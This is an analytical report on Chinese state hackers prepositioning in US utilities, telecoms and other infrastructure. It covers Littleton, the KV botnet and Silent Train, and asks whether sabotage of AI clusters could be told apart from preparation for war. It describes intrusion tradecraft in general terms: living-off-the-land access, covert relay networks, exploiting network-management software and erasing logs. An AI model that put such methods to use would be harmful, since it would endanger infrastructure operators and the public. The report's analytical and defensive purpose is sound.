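# Cyber prepositioning in critical infrastructure, and whether AI sabotage could be told apart from preparation for war

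## What does it mean to preposition in a network?

In computer security, prepositioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network in peacetime so that one can disrupt it later. The word comes from military logistics, where it refers to storing fuel and ammunition near a likely battlefield before fighting starts. US agencies now use it mainly for Chinese state hackers who have entered the networks of American power, water, transport and telecommunications operators and have mostly done little there beyond maintaining their access.

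In November 2023 the FBI telephoned the electric and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, to say that hackers were in its network. They belonged to Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government ties to the Chinese state. They had come in through a year-old flaw in a firewall and gone unnoticed for more than 300 days, according to MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article on the case. They broke nothing, and they never reached the network that runs the utility's equipment, which was kept separate from the office network. According to Dragos, the security company that helped remove them, they were after data about that equipment. Such data is of no obvious use to a thief, though a spy or a saboteur might want it.

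The wall at Littleton separated two kinds of computer. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing, files and user accounts, while operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and cooling plant. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, counts building automation and door-access systems as OT, so a data centre's chillers belong in the category just as a substation does. An office can usually tolerate rebooting a server, but a plant operator may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and puts human safety first and keeping the process running second.

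### From entry to effect

An intruder who wants to damage equipment still has much to do after getting past the firewall. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides the work into two stages. In Stage 1, the intruder enters the network, secures lasting access and learns how the plant works. In Stage 2, the intruder builds an attack for that plant, tests it and delivers it.

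In Stage 1, the intruder starts outside the network by researching the organisation, its systems and its staff. The intruder often gets in through an internet-facing device, such as a router, a firewall or the gateway employees use to work from home. The next requirement is persistence, meaning access that survives a restart, a software update or a changed password. Each point of maintained access inside the network is called a foothold, and a careful intruder keeps several.

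Intruders can use malware to keep a foothold in a network, but security software looks for it. Volt Typhoon prefers living off the land, which means using the victim's own administrative tools and valid accounts. The hackers obtain an administrator's password and log in as the administrator would. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and several allied agencies, reports that the hackers may even have kept to office hours so that their logins would not look odd. This approach hides the intruders and also leaves investigators with less evidence of what they intended. An analyst can take apart a program written to open breakers and see what it was for, but can't infer an intruder's purpose from a log entry showing that an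 administrator signed in.

The intruder then moves from the foothold to other machines, collecting passwords and documents, and in some cases heads for the OT. At one water utility that CISA describes, this took nine months. The intruders went through a file server and the machine that manages user accounts, and ended on a server next to the OT. That server held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies concluded that the intruders might have been able to use those connections but did not report that they had.

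Stage 2 is mostly invisible to the victim. Assante and Lee expected a competent attacker to develop the attack at home from copied data and test it on the same or similar equipment, and only a brazen one to experiment on the live plant. Reliable physical damage requires making a process misbehave in a planned way, which is much harder than cutting operators off from their controls. The easier attack can still disrupt service. In July 2026, at least 12 US states reported attacks on the industrial controllers of water and wastewater utilities. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) attributes the campaign to Iran-backed hackers and notes that operators in several states reportedly lost monitoring and control functions, and with them water pressure.

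A spy takes every step in this sequence up to the attack. Assante and Lee say Stage 1 is best classed as what people have traditionally called espionage. A saboteur also builds and tests the attack, but does so on their own premises. A defender looking only at their own network therefore sees the same thing in both cases until the equipment malfunctions.

Even that last sign can mislead, because some control equipment is so delicate that scanning the network for devices can make its communication cards fail. A spy could cause an outage by accident, and the victim might well mistake it for an attack.

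### Why access comes early, and why it decays

For most serious cyber attacks, much of the preparation has to happen inside the target's network and is useful only against that network. An army, by contrast, can build and test a missile at home and choose the target later. US military doctrine calls this work inside the target's network "operational preparation of the environment". A 2010 Pentagon definition covers both finding a system's weaknesses and taking steps to assure future access to it "during anticipated hostilities".

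Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, found long preparation behind nearly all of the best-known cyberattacks. Months if not years of reconnaissance preceded Stuxnet, the code that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the code would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges. Investigators of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine thought the attackers' greatest strength was their capacity for long reconnaissance, rather than their tools or expertise. Attacks that needed little preparation, such as the Iranian flooding of US bank websites in 2012, did little harm. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that a state that starts preparing after a crisis has begun is almost certainly too late. A government that wants the option of disrupting a rival's power grid in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime, even if it doesn't expect to fight.

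However, Assante and Lee point out that an attacker can skip most of Stage 1 where an operator has connected control equipment directly to the internet. But an attacker planning for a particular war can't count on the right targets being exposed when they are needed.

Access gained early doesn't last, because owners patch the flaw that let the intruder in, change passwords, and replace the server that held the foothold. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons can do harm only for a limited time, which depends on the vulnerability, the kind of access, the payload, the attacker and the defender.

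An intruder's way in through the office network is likely to go stale well before their knowledge of the pumps and breakers does, because OT changes more slowly than IT. NIST puts the typical life of an IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. OT owners also patch slowly, since both the vendor and the user have to test each update first, and some old systems can't be patched at all.

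Intruders have to keep their access current, and each return to a network gives defenders another chance to catch them. CISA and its partners found signs that Volt Typhoon had held footholds in some victims for at least five years. The hackers returned to the same organisations repeatedly to check that their access still worked. From one victim they probably copied the database of user accounts from three separate servers over four years, and from another they took it twice in nine months. These returns reveal little about the hackers' purpose, because a spy who wants to keep reading a target's files also has to refresh stolen passwords.

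### Who is it, what can they do, and what do they want?

A defender who finds a foothold has three things to establish, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

**Attribution** means establishing who carried out an intrusion. The main obstacle is the covert relay network, a set of hijacked routers and other devices through which intruders pass traffic to hide where it comes from. The traffic passes through several of these devices and leaves from one that is usually in the same region as the target, so the victim sees a connection from what looks like a local household. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), issued by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with partners in nine other countries, states that most China-linked hacking groups now use such networks. One network included more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

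These networks keep changing as owners patch or discard old routers, so a list of addresses to block soon goes out of date. The newest arrangement is even harder to track. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reported that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen found Volt Typhoon could assemble a new chain of devices in under two minutes. Sessions lasted about four hours on average.

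Despite this, governments still attribute intrusions, and have named Volt Typhoon with some confidence. But recognising the relay network is not enough to tell what an intrusion was for. According to the NCSC, Volt Typhoon has used covert networks for prepositioning, while another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, has used a different one for espionage. The agency also thinks several groups may share one network.

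**Capability** is what the intruder could do from where they are. It depends on how close they have come to the OT, what they know about the plant, and who is working with them. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets stressed that attacks on physical equipment need engineers as well as hackers. The makers of Stuxnet tested their code on a replica of the Iranian installation, built with centrifuges from Libya. A defender can check which machines an intruder touched, but intelligence agencies would have to find out whether the intruder's government has a replica of the plant. Assante and Lee suggested that these agencies might notice unusual purchases of industrial equipment.

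Uncertainty about what an intruder can do can itself cause damage. In 2021 a criminal gang broke into the IT network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The gang never reached the operational technology (OT) that runs the pipeline, but the company shut the pipeline down, partly because the attack had disrupted billing and partly in case the malware spread.

**Intent** is what the intruder wants the access for, and the technical evidence is weakest on this point. Buchanan and Cunningham list some possible clues. An intrusion that began just before a crisis may be related to it, a sloppy one may be meant for immediate use, and a burst of communication with planted code may come before an attack. None of these is reliable, since routine spying can produce the same signs and an attack can come without them. The choice of target helps somewhat more, because industrial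 control systems hold less that a spy would normally want, but they allow for exceptions here too.

An intruder's purpose can also change. Someone who broke in to read documents can use the same access to wipe them, and the defender would see no sign of the change beforehand. There is some evidence that the first Ukrainian blackout began as an espionage operation. In such a case, a defender investigating early on could not have discovered a plan for sabotage, because the intruders had not yet made one.

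Intent ambiguity means that an observed intrusion fits several purposes. Even specialists' descriptions of the Chinese campaign show this ambiguity. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for a European database of cyber incidents, calls Volt Typhoon's activity a long-running espionage campaign and, in the same sentence, reports the assessment that it was prepositioning.

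### Two reasons to be in the same network

Bamber and Shelley have in mind a conflict over Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the United States, which arms Taiwan, might come to its defence. If it did, American forces would depend on ports, power and communications at home and on Guam, which gives China a reason to want those services to fail. In this report, access that a state keeps so that it can disrupt infrastructure in an armed conflict counts as wartime preparation.

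Some strategists expect the most advanced AI models to give whoever builds them first a decisive lead. A rival that was falling behind would have reason to prevent this, which makes AI projects possible targets. AI sabotage is a state's disruption of a rival's AI project to delay or stop it, and one proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on the threat of such sabotage. The physical target would be an AI cluster, meaning a data centre or a linked group of data centres used to train or run the most advanced models. A cluster needs electricity, cooling and data links, and much of that comes from the same kinds of network in which Volt Typhoon has been found. CISA already lists server-room air conditioning among the systems that an intruder with access to OT could disrupt.

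Suppose a utility whose largest customer is an AI cluster discovers a foothold like the one at Littleton. The intruder has copied some diagrams of the local substation but broken nothing. Could the utility or government agents tell whether the intruder was preparing for a war over Taiwan or preparing to stop a rival's AI project?

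## What have Chinese hackers been found doing inside US infrastructure?

Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publicly identified the hacking group Volt Typhoon in joint reports on 24 May 2023. Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* dates the group's activity from mid-2021 and reports victims on Guam, a US Pacific territory with large American bases, and elsewhere in the United States. Bamber and Shelley list the affected sectors as communications, manufacturing, utilities, transport, construction, shipping, government, information technology and education. Microsoft said the group normally spies, but judged with only moderate confidence that it was now developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

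The main official account is a February 2024 advisory from CISA and its partners, which draws on their investigators' work at victims' sites. The agencies confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some victims were small and had little security of their own, but supplied services to larger organisations or important places. The agencies' evidence suggests that some footholds were at least five years old, which would date the earliest break-ins to early 2019 or before, at least two years before Microsoft's starting date.

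Most of this activity took place in IT networks, but in some cases the hackers moved on towards the OT. They tried vendors' default passwords on OT machines that shared a user account system with the office network. The account database they had copied sometimes gave them working logins to OT systems, and at some sites they could have reached the security cameras. In the most advanced case the agencies confirmed, the hackers moved onto a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies did not report that the hackers changed anything on the first system.

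The US agencies inferred from this pattern, with high confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt OT. The allied agencies made weaker statements about their own countries. Canada's agency thought the direct threat to Canada was probably lower than to the US, though a US outage could spread across the border. The Australian and New Zealand agencies said only that their countries' infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity.

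### One victim in detail

Few victims have spoken publicly. The best-documented case is Littleton, whose general manager, Nick Lawler, gave an interview to *The Register* in March 2025. Lawler said he thought the FBI's call was a scam because the caller wanted to send a link to his personal email address. He hung up and rang the FBI's Boston office, where the same agent answered. The agent said Littleton was on a list of about 200 organisations the hackers had broken into.

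Littleton is an odd target. The utility serves about 15,000 people in two towns and owns no transmission lines. It has no power plants either, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade body for community-owned utilities. Lawler told Lyons that disabling it would have little effect on the wider grid.

The hackers came in through a flaw in a FortiGate firewall. Fortinet, the manufacturer, had released a fix in December 2022, but the contractor that managed Littleton's IT had not installed it by August 2023. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* dates the break-in to February 2023. In August 2023, Littleton began fitting Dragos's sensors to its OT network. The sensors helped Dragos find the hackers moving from machine to machine "close to the utility's OT", using Windows file sharing and remote desktop, which administrators use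 every day. Lyons also mentions communications with China that a town utility had no reason to make.

Federal agents then asked Littleton to leave the hole open so that they could watch the intruders. They installed their own sensors and observed for about a month. Lawler said this made him more uneasy than anything before it, because if something had gone wrong, the utility would have knowingly left itself exposed. The surveillance ended a week before Christmas, when the utility closed the hole.

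A February start means the hackers went unnoticed for at most 289 days, from 1 February to the FBI's call on 17 November 2023. Summaries of the case often say more than 300 days, but that count must include some of the weeks when agents were watching the hackers.

The accounts also disagree about how well Littleton had protected its equipment. MITRE credits the separation between the office and OT networks with keeping the hackers out of the OT. But the American Public Power Association describes a "flat" network, in which anyone with an administrator's password could reach everything, and Dragos lists mixed IT and OT traffic among the utility's problems. The separation may have been partial. Littleton later rebuilt the whole network to isolate its important parts from one another.

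There is a similar disagreement about what the hackers took, and outsiders can't settle it. Dragos told SecurityWeek that the hackers were after operating procedures for the OT and data on the physical layout of the grid. Lawler told Lyons that he "wouldn't say anything related to our substation or our engineering was compromised". Dragos had examined the network, but its published case study advertises its product. Lawler had customers to reassure. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* reports that Dragos held back much of what it knew because law enforcement was still working on the case.

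Lawler still doesn't know why the hackers chose Littleton, "other than we had a hole and they found it". If he is right, the hackers chose some victims mainly because their firewalls were out of date, which makes those victims weak evidence of what China wanted to attack.

Dragos told SecurityWeek that in many cases besides Littleton it had seen the group copy geographic information system data, the digital maps that show where an energy company's lines and equipment are. These thefts complicate the account in the 2024 advisory, in which CISA and its partners endorsed industry reports that the hackers went quiet after stealing passwords and did not take data.

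### Hijacked routers, and what the takedowns achieved

American authorities have mostly targeted the covert relay networks that Chinese hackers use to reach their victims, because they can seize or clean these networks without entering a utility's systems. They first disrupted the KV botnet. A botnet is a set of hijacked devices under one operator's control, and this one consisted largely of home and small-office routers. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that their makers had stopped updating (American Hospital Association [AHA], 2024), so their owners could not have patched them.

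Lumen's *KV-botnet* describes a botnet with two parts. The operators chained together the devices in one part to relay traffic for several Chinese state groups, including Volt Typhoon. They used the other part, which Lumen calls JDY, mainly to scan the internet for potential targets.

In December 2023, with a court's permission, US authorities deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked the routers' contact with the machines that controlled them. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* also mentions steps to prevent reinfection. The hackers lost the use of those routers, but the operation was not designed to remove them from the networks they had already entered.

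The hackers recovered at different speeds. JDY was inactive for only about fifteen days after Lumen exposed the botnet, and it has since grown. Malpedia, a malware catalogue, lists a June 2026 Lumen report on an "expanded" JDY that included other internet-connected devices as well as routers. ITPro's *The infamous Volt Typhoon hacker group is back* reports that SecurityScorecard, another security company, found Volt Typhoon routing traffic between Asia and America through a single hijacked device in New Caledonia. The group had set this up in October 2023, before the takedown.

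A second operation targeted Raptor Train, Flax Typhoon's much larger network of more than 200,000 devices. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*, the hackers tried and failed to stop the FBI from taking it down. Yet the agencies were still warning about both groups in April 2026. The NCSC's joint advisory, covered in Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026), called such networks a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way" of connecting across the internet. Operators lose little when the FBI cleans a few hundred old routers, because they can replace them at almost no expense.

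### Silent Train

By then Volt Typhoon had moved its most sensitive work to a different setup, which Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, named Silent Train and made public on 28 October 2026. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) dates the first consistent activity to November 2023, shortly before the takedown of the KV botnet, and says that activity increased after a second disruption of the botnet.

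With Silent Train, the hackers break into a few devices, link them, and use the chain to enter one target. The devices include home routers and company equipment, inside and outside the United States. Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, reports that the hackers then discard the chain and build a new one for the next job, even when returning to the same victim. This leaves investigators very little to map, whereas an ordinary botnet sends traffic through the same devices for weeks or months, which gives them time to map it.

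The hackers have exploited more than 27 classes of device in these operations. Michael Horka, who led the research, told Kapko that they consistently reserved particular types for particular positions in the chain, as if drawing on an organised inventory. He also said that there isn't one network to take down. Defenders can clean individual devices, but they would also have to stop the group from rebuilding, which the earlier takedowns failed to do even against botnets that stayed in place.

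The method of entry had changed as well. In the intrusions that CISA described in 2024, the hackers got into an office network at its edge and worked their way inwards. Through Silent Train they went for the software that administrators use to run a whole network from one place. Zorz (2026), in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*, names four products in which they used zero-days, which are flaws that the maker has not yet fixed because it doesn't know about them:

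- Versa Director, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator, which manage the connections between an organisation's sites
- N-able N-central, with which IT contractors look after their customers' computers

Lumen counts a fifth case, Quest KACE, as likely.

An intruder who controls one of these products starts with an administrator's view of the network. The intruder does not need to spend months moving from one machine to the next, and so leaves fewer traces. Investigators found remote-control programs that existed only in the machines' memory, and signs that the hackers had stolen passwords and used the products' own features to move files. In several cases the hackers had erased or altered the logs.

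On the same day, researchers at Talos, the security arm of the networking company Cisco, described malware called KeyDrift. A group they label UAT-11473 had put it on Cisco's SD-WAN controllers, where it collects the keys that protect traffic between an organisation's sites. Zorz reports that Talos found this group's infrastructure "overlaps considerably" with Silent Train.

In 2024 the agencies described footholds that the hackers had kept for years, but Zetter reports that they now often stay in a network for only hours or minutes and clean up before leaving. They can return whenever they like with stolen passwords or keys, so a utility that searches its network between visits may find nothing.

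Lumen notified hundreds of victims over three years, including telecoms companies, government bodies, defence contractors, satellite operators, universities with military ties, and operators of water, energy, rail, shipping and aviation services. Hawaii, California and Texas came up most often. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

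The list needs careful reading because it includes IT contractors. A hacker who breaks into a contractor may want access to one of its customers or all of them, or may not have decided yet, and the contractor's name is little help in working out which.

The hackers also stole information useful for spying. Horka told Zetter that his team had seen them take documents on military operations and network structure, and passwords that would give them long-term access. Lumen's researchers agree with the government that the group is prepositioning, but Horka thinks it is also spying.

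### A contractor with several customers

American authorities have found at least one other Chinese group besides Volt Typhoon in energy networks. The group is called QTFY, and the Justice Department (2026) describes it as state-sponsored. Its members worked for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company in Nanjing. On 26 August 2026 the department announced that it and the FBI had seized the internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two hacking platforms that QTFY had built and run.

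The platforms served much the same purpose as the KV botnet. FOX 13 News' *US shuts down China-linked hacking tools accused of targeting NASA, federal agencies* (2026) reports, based on the court documents, that the hackers used them to infect internet-connected devices around the world and route their activity through those devices, so that attacks seemed to come from outside China.

The department names seven of QTFY's victims: NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy, Justice, and Health and Human Services. The information about the power companies comes from court records. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) cites those records in reporting a campaign that had lasted years.

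Most of the named victims hold information that a government would like to read, and few run anything that it would want to switch off in a war. The power companies could have been targeted for either spying or sabotage. FOX 13 News reports that QTFY sold its services to several customers, including at least one Chinese ministry. If one contractor breaks into networks for different clients, investigators could identify the hackers and their employer and still not know who ordered a particular break-in or why.

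The Justice Department's announcement is about denying the hackers their tools. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the bureau had shut the platforms down. The KV botnet's history is a reason to wait before calling the shutdown lasting.

### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

In 2024 it emerged that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large American telecoms companies. Officials and researchers generally describe this as espionage. The hackers stole customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a few people, most of them in government or politics. The group had been preparing for some time. Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841* identifies 45 internet domains connected with Salt Typhoon and with a second group whose infrastructure overlaps with it, the oldest of which was registered in May 2020.

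A victim's industry doesn't reliably show whether hackers are spying or preparing for sabotage, because Volt Typhoon, like Salt Typhoon, has broken into telecoms companies. What the hackers take is a better guide, and it is why people call Salt Typhoon's work espionage, but it has become less useful since researchers found Volt Typhoon taking documents too.

### How complete is the record?

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many networks these groups have entered, and the government itself may not have a full list. The FBI had about 200 organisations on its list in November 2023, and Lumen has since notified hundreds. Some victims may be on both lists, so the figures can't be added together. US officials told reporters in 2024 that any number they gave was "likely an underestimate", according to The Record. Horka also warned Kapko against treating Lumen's findings as a complete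 count.

The known victims are probably not typical of all victims. Lumen describes the organisations it alerted as customers, so its sample may over-represent companies that buy its services. Littleton learned of its intruders from the FBI, and could trace their movements only because it had just joined a subsidised programme for putting sensors on OT networks. By early 2025 the American Public Power Association's cybersecurity programmes had funded projects at 32 utilities. A small utility with neither sensors nor a call from the FBI could have had the same intruders without knowing it.

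Nearly all the technical detail comes from governments and security companies, which have the best access to the evidence but also something to gain from a frightening account. Zetter, who has covered Volt Typhoon for years, points out that officials long called the group ultra-sophisticated while offering little evidence, and regards Lumen's report as the first to describe its methods properly. China denies involvement in the Volt Typhoon break-ins.

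The group names are also an imprecise guide to who carried out an intrusion. Each company groups intrusions using its own evidence and labels, so two break-ins under the same name may be the work of different teams with different orders. Dragos says only that the group it tracks as Voltzite "overlaps with" Volt Typhoon, and Talos is about as cautious about UAT-11473.

No public account blames Volt Typhoon, QTFY or Salt Typhoon for an outage or damaged equipment in the United States, whereas the Iran-linked attacks on water utilities in July 2026 did interrupt service. Dragos said in early 2024 that it had not seen Volt Typhoon hack control systems and cause disruption. Bamber and Shelley's entry of September 2026 still classifies the campaign as data theft and hijacking, and Lumen's findings a month later concern theft, access and concealment. An operator could mistake a brief test of an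 attack for an ordinary fault, particularly if the hackers had wiped the logs, but there is no public evidence that they have run such a test.

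## Why do US agencies read the intrusions as preparation for a war over Taiwan?

US agencies have not published a Chinese order or plan that explains the break-ins. They infer the purpose from which organisations the hackers chose, where in the networks they went, how long they stayed and what they left alone. The public evidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt equipment is fairly good, but the evidence that they would do so in a war over Taiwan is weaker, and most of it comes from outside the hacked networks.

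### From targets to purpose

In 2024 CISA and its partners concluded that Volt Typhoon's choice of targets and its behaviour were "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". A town water company, for example, has few secrets for a foreign intelligence service to steal. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because the agencies did not name the victims. The choice of targets might have a different explanation if many of the victims supplied military bases, or had simply failed to patch a firewall, as Littleton's manager suspects of his own utility.

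The hackers' interest in OT is harder to explain as espionage. They tried default passwords on OT machines and in one case got onto a control system, which someone looking for documents has little reason to do. But the agencies found only that the hackers had access, and nothing planted to do damage. The hackers mostly used software already on the victims' systems, and the tools they brought in were for remote access, scanning and stealing passwords, according to CISA. Two papers go further than this evidence allows. *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, repeats a description of the intrusions as "digital booby traps". Rosenzweig (2024), in *Volt Typhoon and the Disruption of the U.S. Cyber Strategy*, takes the agencies to mean that the hackers were planting "malicious software packages".

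The agencies also took the hackers' years of near-inactivity as a sign of "persistence rather than immediate exploitation". The inactivity is good evidence against ordinary crime, since a criminal would have tried to make money from the access, but it is weaker evidence about what the hackers were waiting for.

The last step in the agencies' argument, that the hackers took passwords and left other data alone, has held up worst, because Dragos and Lumen later reported thefts that included grid maps and military documents. The grid maps would help a saboteur as much as a spy, so they don't count against the agencies' conclusion. But the military documents are what a spy would want, so the agencies can no longer cite an absence of theft as evidence against spying.

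### Why Taiwan?

None of this points to a particular war. The link to Taiwan begins with geography, especially Guam's location. The island's bases would be "key to responding" to a conflict in the region, according to a Reuters report quoted by Government Technology. In testimony to a House committee in January 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argued that Chinese leaders understand America would struggle to mobilise quickly if its mainland ports, railways and airports failed. It also argued that the success of an attack on Taiwan could depend on how fast reinforcements arrived (FDD, 2025).

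The Pentagon had reached a similar view in its 2023 cyber strategy, which judged that in a conflict China "likely intends" to launch destructive cyberattacks on the American homeland to hinder mobilisation, spread chaos and divert attention (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). Chinese military thinking also supports this view. American defence strategists cited in Inside Cybersecurity's *China views cyberspace as core to military, economic ambitions* (2024) regard "system destruction warfare", which means disabling the systems an enemy's forces depend on, as a dominant influence on how China builds its own forces.

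However, Guam would matter in almost any war in the western Pacific, including one that began in the South China Sea or as a conflict with Japan. Analysts link the intrusions to Taiwan because they think Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between China and the United States, and they would think so even without the intrusions.

Many of the known victims also have no part in moving troops. The intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment, excerpted in the University of South Florida's *US Threat Assessment* (2024), can still account for them because it lists three aims of a Chinese cyber strike: to impede American decision-making, to cause panic and to interfere with the deployment of forces. Hacking a port could delay troops, and hacking a small-town water plant could cause panic. These aims are broad enough to cover almost any American utility, so the choice of targets does little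 to test whether the intrusions are preparation for a war over Taiwan.

### What the confidence levels cover

The stated confidence levels apply to narrower claims than "China is preparing for a war over Taiwan". Microsoft's 2023 assessment, made with moderate confidence, was about disrupting communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI assessed with high confidence that the hackers were positioning themselves on IT networks so that they could move to OT and disrupt it.

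The three agencies expressed high confidence about what the access was for, but not about when the hackers would use it. On timing, they said only that they were "concerned about the potential" for disruption in the event of geopolitical tensions or military conflict. Elsewhere in the advisory they wrote of "a major crisis or conflict with the United States", without giving a confidence level. None of these statements mentions Taiwan.

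The US intelligence agencies have changed the wording of their joint annual threat assessments from year to year. In 2024 they wrote that the operations were "probably" meant to preposition attacks on infrastructure in Guam and to make it possible to disrupt communications with Asia. "Probably" expresses likelihood, so it can't be ranked against a confidence level, which describes how good the evidence is. In 2025 the agencies dropped "probably". MeriTalk quotes them describing Volt Typhoon as a "campaign to preposition access on critical infrastructure for attacks during crisis or conflict".

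In its latest assessment, from March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) states that China and Russia are continuing their "pre-positioning efforts" for use against the United States, but does not name Volt Typhoon. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticises the omission, and The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understated both the cyber threat and China's Taiwan strategy.

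Yet the 2026 wording on Taiwan itself is unusually specific. The agencies wrote that if the United States intervened in a conflict over the island, it "probably would face significant but recoverable disruptions to its transportation sector" from Chinese cyberattacks. This is a forecast about a war and doesn't explain why hackers entered any particular network. The Pentagon described similarly limited damage in 2023, when it said China could cause "localized, temporary disruptions" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Defense Department Report Highlights Cyber Threat from China*). A temporary disruption might be enough for an attacker who wanted to delay reinforcements.

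The same assessment states that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) states that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, which is compatible with not having decided to fight one. A government that had set no date for a war would still need its access ready in advance. The Pentagon report also calls Volt Typhoon a "cyberespionage" campaign, even though the same sentence warns that the hackers' capabilities could disrupt the US military in a conflict.

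Outsiders can check only part of this. CISA and its partners published much of the evidence behind their 2024 judgement, with the victims' names removed. The intelligence agencies published no comparable evidence for their claims about what Beijing would do in a war, or about whether its leaders have chosen a date. In 2026 they offered policymakers more information "in a classified setting". They may have human sources or intercepted messages that tie the hacking to plans for Taiwan, but the public cannot verify that.

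### The Geneva meeting

The most direct link to Taiwan in the public record is a newspaper report of a private meeting between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025), the Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions at ports, water utilities, airports and other targets to growing American support for Taiwan. Wang Lei, a cyber official in China's foreign ministry, made the remarks after the Americans warned about the dangers of prepositioning in civilian infrastructure. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, his remarks startled the Americans, who were used to hearing Chinese officials blame a criminal group.

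China's reported admission that it was behind Volt Typhoon was less clear than the news headline suggests. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a passage in which a former US official called the Chinese remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan, which suggests that some did not. The account relies on unnamed sources, and neither government has released a transcript. China's foreign ministry rejected it as a "distortion of facts", according to a *Global Times* headline that a reader posted under Schneier's article.

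If the *Journal*'s account is right, Wang was talking about American policy in peacetime, which a warning might change. His remarks would fit an attempt to frighten Washington away from Taiwan at least as well as they fit a plan to attack during a war. The Americans had also been publicising the break-ins for more than a year by then, so a Chinese official might have seen a chance to use the exposed access, whatever the hackers' original purpose.

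### What China says in public

China's public position is that the United States made up Volt Typhoon. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) issued three reports on the subject, in April, July and October 2024. The July report, quoted in Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024), alleges that US intelligence agencies ran a "misinformation campaign" aimed at Congress and taxpayers, and manipulated security companies into helping. In the October report, CVERC (2024) called the affair "a political farce written, directed and acted by the U.S. federal government" and accused the United States of prepositioning through backdoors in internet products.

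CVERC argued on technical grounds that Dark Power, a ransomware gang, was behind the real attacks. It cited two security companies, Trellix and ThreatMon, which had published the digital fingerprint of a piece of the gang's ransomware, which CVERC connected to internet addresses also linked to Volt Typhoon. Trellix rejected this use of its work, and its researcher Fokker told The Record that CVERC had used the company's blog "to support a false conclusion". CVERC had also misread a report by Mandiant, another security company, treating a description of what Mandiant itself had seen as a contradiction of CISA's broader warning.

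ThreatMon amended its report after publication, and CVERC presented the change as proof of a cover-up. In Global Times' *US company revises evidence after truth about 'Volt Typhoon' revealed by China* (2024), CVERC's researchers say that the US government told companies to alter their reports. The Record reports that another Western company disputed CVERC's account.

Even if the shared addresses were real, they would prove little, because unrelated hackers can pass traffic through the same hijacked devices. A ransomware gang makes money by announcing itself and demanding payment, so it would be unlikely to stay silent for years. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* suggests that CVERC also meant its October report to stir up the American debate over the surveillance law Section 702, to support the removal of foreign technology from Chinese government systems, and to distract from Chinese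 spying in Europe.

The denials don't help establish the purpose of the intrusions, because CVERC maintains that Chinese state hackers did not carry them out and so gives no innocent explanation for them.

### Other explanations

China may want the option of disrupting American infrastructure in any serious conflict, without having a particular one in mind. This explanation fits the published evidence at least as well as a Taiwan plan does, and it is close to what CISA and its partners wrote. It would be more likely if the victims were scattered across the country regardless of their military use. A cluster of victims along the routes that forces would take to the Pacific, or a burst of activity before a crisis over Taiwan, would favour the Taiwan explanation. The three states that came up most often among the victims in Lumen's data were California, Hawaii and Texas. Hawaii fits a Pacific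 war well, but California and Texas are the two most populous states, so one would expect to find many victims there anyway.

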